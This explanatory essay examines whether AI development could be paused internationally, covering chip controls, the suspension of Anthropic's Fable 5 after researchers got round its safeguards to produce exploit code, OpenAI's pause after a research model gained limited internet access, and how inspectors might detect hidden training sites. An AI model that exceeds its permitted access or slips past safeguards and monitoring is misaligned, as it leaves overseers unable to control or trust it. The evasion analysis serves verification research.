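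Chip controls can't stop distillation, because developers can copy a model's abilities by querying it through an ordinary account. But a developer that relies on copying has to wait for someone else to build a better model.

### How far behind is China?

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, using satellite images of the cooling equipment. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. China has enough electricity, but without Nvidia's newest chips, a Chinese site would do only about 40% as much work as an American one that used the same amount of power, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

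Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site. If their chips sustained 40% of their top speed, Horinger could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days and Colossus 2 in less than three. The controls have made Chinese training slower and smaller, but runs of that size are still possible.

China's share of the world's AI computing power is probably a little over a tenth. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Nvidia's shipments for the year and a few million from other makers would bring that to about 40 million by the end of 2026. The Institute for Progress puts China's total at 4.6 million, including smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gave an earlier estimate of about 2.8 million in April. The two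 estimates used different methods, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of how fast China's supply is growing.

The gap in ability between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. It also found that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on the market.

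Chinese models seem to lag further in hacking ability. Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the latest American models, and in October Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind on such tasks. All these figures compare models that outsiders can test, and American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the true gap is probably longer.

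### How much of the lag do the controls explain?

If the leader has *A* times as much training compute as the follower, and the compute needed to match a given ability falls *r*-fold each year, the follower needs ln *A* / ln *r* years to reach the leader's current ability. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China. That implies a Chinese lag of twelve months if *r* is 16, MIRI's lower rate, and about eight months if *r* is 60, its higher rate.

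*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the institute's own analysis gives a lag of about thirteen months without distillation, but that the observed lag is only about six and a half months. The institute attributes the difference to distillation. This split is rough, because the measured fall in compute needs probably already includes some gains from copying.

None of this shows how many chips China would have had without the controls. American companies would still have had more than Chinese ones, because they spend much more. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five biggest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, against $102 billion for their main Chinese counterparts. If both sides could buy the same chips at the same price, American companies might have 7.5 times as many. On the institute's scale,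 that would mean a lag of about nine and a half months before distillation and under five after it. The controls would then explain only about two of the six and a half months.

Two months is a low estimate of the controls' effect, since Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips. If they would have matched American spending, the controls explain the whole lag. The lower half of that range seems more likely, partly because American AI firms raised about 23 times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2025, though the Chinese figure leaves out much government money.

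A delay of a few months does little for anyone who hoped to keep a capability out of China permanently, but it is more useful to someone who wants time to fix software before a hacking tool becomes widely available.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Shortly afterwards, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had got round some of Fable's safeguards. They had prompted it to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit what it found.

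Demir (2026), citing Axios, reported that at 1 pm on Friday 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone that evening.

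A government order led Anthropic to disable a new commercial model worldwide within about five hours. The order worked because Anthropic controlled the computers running the model and obeyed. The same order would not have disabled copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

Anthropic objected that the finding was minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and a much smaller Anthropic model. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but anyone with access to those models could check. If Anthropic is right, the order kept Fable's users from an ability that other models still offered.

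The next day, Z.ai, a Beijing company, began rolling out GLM-5.2, an open-weight model reportedly trained entirely on Huawei chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. The company's shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday. Z.ai said in a post that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment", Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. Price gave customers another reason to switch, because Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a piece of text, roughly a word) and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48.

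GLM-5.2 was a weaker substitute for Fable 5, scoring 1,266 against Fable's 1,587 on a test of business documents, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Under the usual interpretation of such scores, judges would prefer Fable's work about 86% of the time. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover, also beat GLM-5.2, with 1,356. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 long before the order, so the order could have brought it customers but did not cause it to build the model.

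The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 back to a group of approved American organisations. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers had Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to new models for testing. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes how OpenAI, meanwhile, had limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies at the government's request. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July.

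The order restricted who could use the models but left Anthropic free to train the next ones. Its ban on foreign employees could still have hurt research if it had lasted. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that several of the company's best-known researchers were born abroad, though Reuters could not establish their citizenship. The episode is good evidence that a government can stop a release, but very weak evidence about whether it could stop development.

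Some of the displacement may come later. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, said no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality, and that other governments would reconsider which suppliers to trust. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for cyber defence. South Korea was already paying companies to build Korean models. Each country that builds its own frontier model for fear of losing access to America's adds another developer that a global body would have to persuade.

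### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, according to its own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and now trains frontier models without live internet access.

Competitors showed little sign of slowing because of the pause. Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model that autumn, but as part of Amodei's own plan for pacing the frontier. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI had already shelved an earlier version because it did badly in alignment tests, which probably delayed the company more than the pause did. Eleven days are too few to change a ranking that depends on months of work. The pause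 does show that a leading company can stop for safety reasons and stay among the leaders.

### Would a halt hand the lead to careless builders?

Critics of a pause argue that the people most willing to stop are those most worried about safety, so a pause would leave the work to everyone else. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who also argued that year that AI would be easy to control, made this case in detail in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She expected any realistic pause to leave some countries out. Researchers who cared least about safety would move to those countries or work for them remotely, and illegal laboratories in the pausing countries would rent hardware abroad. Governments outside the agreement would see a chance to get ahead. When the pause ended, developers would have accumulated unused chips and ideas, and AI might advance suddenly.

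*The Perils of Pausing AI*, published by the Washington Free Beacon in August 2026, updates this argument by adding that the dangerous tools have already spread. It says that Chinese hackers have used an open-weight model to break into Taiwanese government websites, that no sane leader would give up advanced defences while such attacks continue, and that unilateral disarmament "does not work".

Belrose was right that developers would rent hardware abroad, although the clearest examples are Chinese companies avoiding a foreign country's controls. She was also right that realistic limits would leave some countries out.

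Whether American companies would lose their lead by halting depends on how long they stop. If Chinese developers are three to seven months behind, American companies could stop together for a few weeks and stay ahead. They would probably lose their lead if they stopped for two years while Chinese developers continued. Even then, the Chinese developers might slow down as they caught up, because they would have no stronger models to distil and, by the Institute for Progress's estimate, only a sixteenth of the American companies' training compute. The leaders have never stopped for long enough to test this.

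Developers behind the leaders are more careless in some ways. A user who moved from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 gave up a model with layers of safeguards for one that anybody could modify. But according to Graylin, the Chinese government checks many models before release. Leading American developers have also had serious accidents, including the July break-ins. Their head start is worth protecting only to the extent that they use it to be careful.

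The argument about defences does not distinguish between limits on developing new models and limits on access to existing ones. Stopping the development of stronger models would not take existing ones away from the people who patch software. The June order interrupted defensive work because it cut off access to a finished model.

A country that adopts a halt can also restrain its rivals somewhat without their agreement, if it supplies their chips and is willing to lose the sales. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill that would ban the construction of new AI computing capacity in the United States, along with related exports. The Washington Free Beacon says this would let other countries surpass America. But if most of China's compute still comes from American-designed chips, ending exports would slow China as well, though it would also give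 Huawei a larger market.

### A limit that one rival set for another

The chip controls are an imperfect test of a global rule because the United States imposed them on China while continuing to advance its own AI. China had good reason to see them as an attempt to keep it weak. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Gordon that the Anthropic order was "a great move for China", which had responded to the chip controls by building its own chips and software. A rule that applied equally to American companies would give Beijing less reason to evade it, and Chinese developers might buy fewer smuggled chips if they no longer had to catch up with anyone.

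Enforcement might be weaker under a rule that bound every country, though. The US government enforces its current chip export controls, however unevenly, because it expects to gain from them. Under a global rule, it would also have to deny chips to American companies, which are Nvidia's biggest customers.

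## Could inspectors find a hidden AI project, and for how long?

If the United States and China agreed to limit their AI developers, each would want proof that the other had no secret project. With today's methods, inspectors could probably find a data centre big enough to train a frontier model. They would struggle to find a data centre with only a thousand chips, and a thousand chips can do more every year.

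### A draft treaty for Washington and Beijing

The most detailed plan for such checks is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A technical body under the council would track chips, approve training runs and adjust the agreement's limits as AI changed, though either country could veto its decisions. Other countries would join later, partly to buy AI chips, which would generally not be sold to outsiders.

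The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, because people have already downloaded many of them and could otherwise keep improving them.

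These limits are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model in 2024, so the treaty would ban another training run of that size. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for things like medical tools and self-driving cars.

Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and put it in a declared site that inspectors could watch. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely if the authorities had to move them.

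A member that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters vote of that treaty's council. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries keep spying on each other and see everything the technical body collects. If one still denied the other access, the other could leave the treaty on 12 months' notice, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

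Scher and his colleagues describe their numbers as guesses. They concede that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, end the United States' lead, expose some secrets and create powers that governments could abuse. They also say no government currently has the political will to adopt it. They thought the treaty would be enough to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", but that progress in AI could make it less effective.

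The treaty concentrates on training because of an August 2025 assumption that the models available then could not do much to help build superintelligence. That assumption is now out of date, because models have begun to do some AI research themselves. Inspectors would therefore also have to check what people use models for, which is much more intrusive than checking training.

### Watching known chips and new ones

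*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for policing AI chips (a GPU is the chip that most AI runs on). It divides the work into three tasks: stopping the misuse of chips at monitored sites, making sure that every new chip goes to such a site, and finding chips that are already hidden. Most of the proposals focus on monitored sites, but the paper concludes that hidden chips are the harder problem.

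Inspectors could check a monitored site in many ways. Cameras would show whether anyone removed a chip. Meters on the power supply and the network would give a rough idea of what the chips were doing, because training makes chips exchange far more data than answering questions does. For the same reason, inspectors could fit slow connections between chips that let a site run models but not train large ones. They could also rerun a sample of the operator's declared work and see whether the results matched.

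If these checks left any doubt, inspectors could turn the power off. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring would keep working even if dangerous models came to need far less compute, because inspectors would already be watching every chip in the building and could cut power to all of them. Monitoring would cost more, however, because more sites would be capable of breaking the rules.

Inspectors can't yet monitor AI chips remotely. The draft treaty cites an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to build chips with monitoring features that a capable government could not easily defeat. Until then, inspectors would have to monitor the chips in person or keep them switched off.

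New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these factories could count each chip and follow it to a declared site. If they lost track of a factory's output, the treaty would require the factory to stop making AI chips.

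Huawei's chips come from Chinese factories, so American inspectors would need access to those too. Smugglers would still try to divert chips from any factory, as they have under the American export controls. But they would have to get past inspectors at both the factory and the destination, whereas an exporter today often loses track of a chip after the first sale.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect one part of this system to weaken. Nobody can secretly build a factory for frontier chips today, but a hidden factory might become possible if simpler chips became good enough for dangerous models. They point out that the factory would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

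### Finding chips that somebody has already hidden

If inspectors could follow every new chip, they would need to search only for the chips that existed when the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten used data on 20.2 million AI chips from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

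A million chips could do a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month. But a single site holding them all would need about a gigawatt of electricity, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and nobody could hide that. The danger is that a government might gather only 10,000 or 100,000 chips.

Inspectors may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had located sites holding only about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though it was looking only for the largest sites, which it finds through satellite images, building permits and company statements. A typical find is Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, which has about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to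 a significant amount of compute. It also says that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it.

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. At about 1,000 H100-equivalents, a site's cooling resembles that of a hospital or a hotel. At 100, the site has no distinctive feature that a satellite could detect.

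Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and inspectors could look into each of them. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the smallest of these. The draft treaty would allow 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

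The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents could be too high or too low. It rests on one study with a handful of small sites, and intelligence agencies may be able to find sites below that size. But it applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government hiding a site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one near the larger end would be difficult. Scher and his colleagues had reached similar conclusions. They thought that agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, were unsure about 1,000, and expected sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

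A private company would find it harder to hide an AI project than a government would. The police can demand a company's sales records, question its suppliers and search its buildings. When the government itself runs the secret project, its police will not help, and foreign inspectors learn only what the government shows them or what their own spies discover.

Insiders are therefore important, and the draft treaty promises asylum to people who report violations, and to their families. Suppose a secret project employs 200 people and each has a 0.5% chance per year of reporting it. The project then has about a 37% chance of staying secret for one year and a 5% chance for three. With 20 people, the chances are 90% and 74%.

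The Soviet germ weapons programme took 17 years to come to light, which suggests that 0.5% may be too high for a police state. A project in a more open country would probably leak sooner.

### How long would a hidden site need?

If each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 40% of its top speed, a hidden site with 1,000 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. A site with 10,000 would reach 10^25 FLOP in the same time, but would need about eight years to reach 10^27. The draft treaty assumes faster, less precise arithmetic, which would divide all these times by about 2.5.

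Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would make training illegal above a set amount of computation. Scher and his colleagues set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, and Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10^25. Anthony Aguirre set it at 10^27, as did Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Time for 1,000 H100s | Time for 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to get there in a year |
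|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10 months | 29 days | 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 80,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 80,000 |

A low limit is therefore much harder to enforce than a high one. Breaking a limit of 10^27 FLOP within a year would take 80,000 chips, which inspectors would have a good chance of finding. Eighty chips could break a limit of 10^24 FLOP in the same time, and no satellite could find those. That is why Scher and his colleagues want to register every cluster of more than 16 chips, since 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

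A high limit is easier to enforce because developers can do more without breaking it. Miotti and Aguirre both add a second limit, on how fast a site can calculate. Miotti's is 10^19 operations per second, the top speed of 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre's is ten times higher. A site that suddenly broke the rules would need about ten months to train a model beyond the legal size at Aguirre's speed limit and years at Miotti's, which would give other governments plenty of time to notice.

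A secret training run slightly over a low limit would be a violation but might do little harm. Scher and his colleagues set the limit at 10^24 FLOP because they expected models of that size to be safe with 2025 methods, and they wanted a margin for progress. The more serious question is when a site too small to find could train a dangerous model.

These times also cover only the final training run. A secret project would first have to collect chips, set up a building and run many experiments, some of which would fail. Inspectors might have a year or more to notice it before the final run began. But the secret CFC-11 factories and Iraq's bomb programme both ran for years before outsiders found them. If inspectors started looking only after a month-long training run had begun, they would have very little time to find it.

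### Why a smaller site will do every year

The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, mostly because researchers find better training methods and data. The draft treaty uses a 2024 estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. MIRI's newer estimate, a factor of 16 to 60, is for developers catching up with a leader.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train today. Doing so within a year would require about 80,000 H100s, and inspectors could probably find a site that large. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, 10,000 chips will be enough after ln 8 / ln *r* years, and 1,000 chips after ln 80 / ln *r* years.

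| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Years until 10,000 H100s are enough | Years until 1,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The slowest rate is probably the most relevant one if the treaty works. The faster rates depend on having a leader to learn from, and if everyone stopped, the leaders would have no new discoveries to leak. At first, though, a secret project could still benefit from unpublished discoveries the leaders had made before the treaty. A treaty signed today might therefore give inspectors one to four years before a 1,000-chip site became a serious danger, or longer if the treaty also slowed research.

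Better chips also shrink the site needed for a given amount of computing. Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha data centre to grow from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, while the power used by its computing equipment rises from 237 to only 395 megawatts. Each megawatt would then support about 2,300 H100-equivalents, compared with 840 now. If satellites still needed about 10 megawatts to recognise a site, the smallest site they could reliably find would have about 23,000 H100-equivalents, rather than 10,000.

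The largest sites are getting easier to see. The record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Inspectors can therefore be fairly confident of finding anyone who tries to build the world's most capable model, but much less confident of finding someone who tries to match the best model of a year or two ago. That matters a great deal if last year's best model was already dangerous.

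A developer might also spread one training run over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the treaty's original wording banned this, but many of the sites would have been too small to require registration. MIRI has since added a limit on a cluster's memory, which it estimates would nearly double the cost of such a scheme and require five times as many sites, or tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit each one, and any of them could report it, so MIRI thinks nobody could keep the whole network secret.

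This argument is convincing for a frontier-sized training run, but it weakens as the compute needed falls, because a smaller run requires fewer sites and technicians.

### Can a treaty restrict research?

If chips are limited but research continues, the limit on chips has to keep shrinking. If it shrank by a factor of three each year, the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to a single H100 in two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so the limit would fall to their level after another one to two years. Scher and his colleagues do not want governments to monitor home computers, and doubt that governments could. They would restrict research instead, though they say this is normally a bad idea.

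The draft treaty would cover research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover work on better AI chips and on ways of training models outside monitored sites. Governments would have to ban the most dangerous part of this work and monitor the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain unrestricted.

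Governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

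Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods governments could use to check such a ban. To find secret projects, for example, they could reward whistleblowers, interview researchers, use international search warrants and run undercover operations. At companies that had declared themselves, they could place resident auditors and use AI systems that read the company's code and alert inspectors only when something looks forbidden. Inspectors could also review the code behind every large training run. If a run used a method that nobody had published, someone must have been doing secret research. This would make it harder for a secret project to test an idea at a small hidden site and then use it at a large monitored one.

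The biggest difficulty is that research needs so little equipment. An earlier MIRI study found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret group would still need more chips to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

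Inspectors would also have few people to watch. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, and most of them would probably obey the law. He guesses that making this research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its present level, though he calls this speculative.

If progress slowed in proportion to research effort, cutting that effort to 10% would make the compute needed fall a tenth as fast. At the slowest rate in the table, 1,000 chips would then be enough after 40 years instead of four. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the remaining researchers might be the most determined ones and a single discovery can be worth years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of progress at the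 slowest rate.

AI systems that do research would weaken the restriction much more. Scher expects them to do much of the research, and possibly all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model but hardly any human researchers, so it would have few employees who need salaries, fear prison or might report it. Scher therefore regards secret data centres as the hardest part of the problem, especially if such models exist before a treaty does. The best way to protect a research ban may be to stop developers from building or publishing those models.

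#### The cost to privacy and science

Some of Scher's 28 methods would intrude on many people. Software on researchers' work computers would report to inspectors. Researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones, submit papers to the authorities before publication, and take lie detector tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable. Classifiers would have to scan the prompts and answers of every AI service that could help with forbidden research, which might include most people's conversations with chatbots.

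Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A government could, for example, accuse its critics of doing dangerous research. Whistleblower rewards carry much less of this risk, and Scher considers them and ordinary intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find secret projects. The United States already pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

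Deciding which research to forbid would also be hard. Somebody who finds a cheaper way to train a model that reads X-rays may have found a cheaper way to train any model. The draft treaty would leave that decision to the technical body, which would have to keep reconsidering it as the science changed. The body would probably be too restrictive, like the ethics boards that delayed human challenge trials. Most of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences have nothing to do with superintelligence.

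### How much checking is enough?

No single method is foolproof, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) acknowledges, but several together can cover one another's gaps. A project that satellites missed might still be exposed if it bought chips from a smuggler under surveillance or if an employee reported it. Governments, not inspectors, would still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

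In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Americans asked for seven. The inspections mattered because scientists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. But Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept.

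The same question would be harder to settle for AI, because one data centre may serve customers, scientists and spies. An inspector who measured a training run closely enough to be sure it was legal might also learn how many chips the country could use in a crisis and what its military was working on. Daley thinks this could trap negotiators, because a government that feared spying would limit what inspectors could see, leaving its rival with more doubt, and the rival's politicians would then demand more access than before.

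He suggests that engineers design tools that reveal only whether a rule has been broken, and that both countries test them together before they negotiate. Nobody has shown that such tools would work against a determined government. The draft treaty would allow gentler checks at military data centres, which may be the only way to get generals to accept it. But a government that wanted to cheat would probably put its secret project in one of those centres.

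The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections in 1963, so they banned only the nuclear tests that everyone could detect, which were those in the air, in space and under water. They went on testing underground for decades. An AI treaty could likewise limit only the training runs that inspectors can reliably see. The superpowers could accept underground testing because it added little to arsenals that were already enormous, but a hidden training run might produce something that nobody else had.

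## Could anyone punish or reward the strongest states enough to keep them in?

Finding a hidden training run in China or the United States would not stop it, just as exposure did not stop North Korea's bomb programme or Assad's chlorine attacks. A government keeps to an agreement if it expects cheating to do it more harm than good, or if staying in gives it benefits it badly wants to keep. Both conditions are hardest to meet for China and the United States, which own most of the world's AI chips.

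### What deters criminals and what deters governments

The best evidence about threats comes from crime. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of studies in *Deterrence* and concluded that the likelihood of arrest deters people more than the severity of the punishment. When Richmond, Virginia, began sending armed felons to federal courts, which gave much longer sentences, there was no apparent effect on gun murders. Penalties in Florida rise sharply at 18, but young people there did not commit noticeably fewer crimes after turning 18. In California, people who faced 25 years or more for a third serious conviction were arrested about 20% less often than similar people who did not, a modest effect for such a severe penalty.

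A much smaller threat worked better in an experiment on people who owed court fines. Many paid when a short jail stay was imminent and nearly certain. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin takes the name as a reminder that the certainty of a consequence deters people only if the consequence is unpleasant.

No police force can arrest a superpower, so catching one breaking the rules does not end the offence the way catching a burglar usually does. Governments also plan more carefully than most criminals, and in at least one case a severe punishment seems to have deterred them even though it was unlikely. During the Cold War, many Europeans doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris, but even a small chance of nuclear war was probably enough to make Soviet leaders cautious. *Deterrence* therefore does not show that severity is unimportant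 between states. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* explains that in the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, severity matters more than certainty to people who dislike risk, and the reverse is true for people who enjoy it. A government that thinks it is losing a race may be more willing to gamble, in which case certainty may matter more.

Nagin's evidence that harsher punishment does little to deter people comes mostly from adding years to prison sentences that were already long. He thinks a small punishment deters considerably more than none. Since the United States and China currently expect almost no punishment for anything they do with AI, even a moderate penalty could change their behaviour if it were likely.

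But a cheating state would be punished only if several steps all succeeded. Nagin points out that the certainty of punishment is a product of separate probabilities, such as the chance of arrest and the chance of conviction after arrest. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of finding a secret AI project, and other governments have a 70% chance of accepting the evidence and, if they accept it, a 30% chance of agreeing to act. The state would face only about a 17% chance of punishment, even with good inspectors.

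### How large would the penalty have to be?

In the first version of the two-player game described earlier, a developer gets 3 if both sides hold back and 4 if it builds alone, so it gains 1 by cheating. If the others catch it with probability *p* and impose a penalty *P*, but it keeps its lead even when caught, it does better by holding back only when *p* × *P* is more than 1. The penalty must exceed 2 if the chance of detection is 50%, and 10 if it is 10%.

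If a sole lead in AI were worth 9 instead of 4, a state that cheated would gain 6 instead of 1, so every penalty would have to be six times as large.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if a sole lead is worth 4 | Penalty needed if a sole lead is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | More than 1.1 | More than 6.7 |
| 50% | More than 2 | More than 12 |
| 10% | More than 10 | More than 60 |

In this game, a country's total payoff from joint restraint is only 3. A penalty of 12 is four times that, and it is hard to think of anything short of war that would hurt a superpower so much.

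A ban can raise the value of a sole lead from roughly 4 to roughly 9. In an open race, rivals copy the leader's work within months. Under a ban, rivals that comply have stopped training, declared their chips and let their research teams disperse, so a state that cheats could stay ahead for years. The gain from cheating therefore grows as more states comply. Similarly, when air patrols scared off most drug-smuggling pilots, the fee for a flight rose sixfold.

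For AI, this temptation would probably be stronger in the United States than in China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't follow the American leaders. If American companies stopped, a Chinese project that carried on in secret would have to make new advances itself, with far fewer chips. An American project that carried on would lose much less, because it was already in the lead.

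The calculation so far assumes that a cheat keeps its winnings after it is caught. If early detection lets the others catch up, leaving both sides with payoffs near 1, the cheat's average payoff is 4 − 3*p*, which is less than 3 once the chance of early detection exceeds one third. If the lead is worth 9, the average payoff is 9 − 8*p*, and the chance has to exceed three quarters. Nobody needs to impose a fine, because losing the agreement is the penalty. The MIRI draft treaty would discipline its two leading members in essentially this way, since if one cheats, the other can leave and start building again. Governments would find this threat easy to carry out, but it depends on early detection, and carrying it out restarts the race that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

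### The veto

Only the UN Security Council can legally order every country to impose sanctions, and it can also authorise force. Any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto such a decision, including one aimed at itself. The great powers insisted on this in 1945. When smaller countries objected at the founding conference in San Francisco, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could defeat the veto but would then have no UN, and ripped up a copy of the draft charter.

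The Council can still act against other states. China and Russia voted for every round of sanctions it imposed on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. As relations worsened, they vetoed further sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the existing ones. If the United States and China agreed to limit dangerous AI, they could probably use the Council to put pressure on a third country, but the Council could not act against either of them.

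### Sanctions

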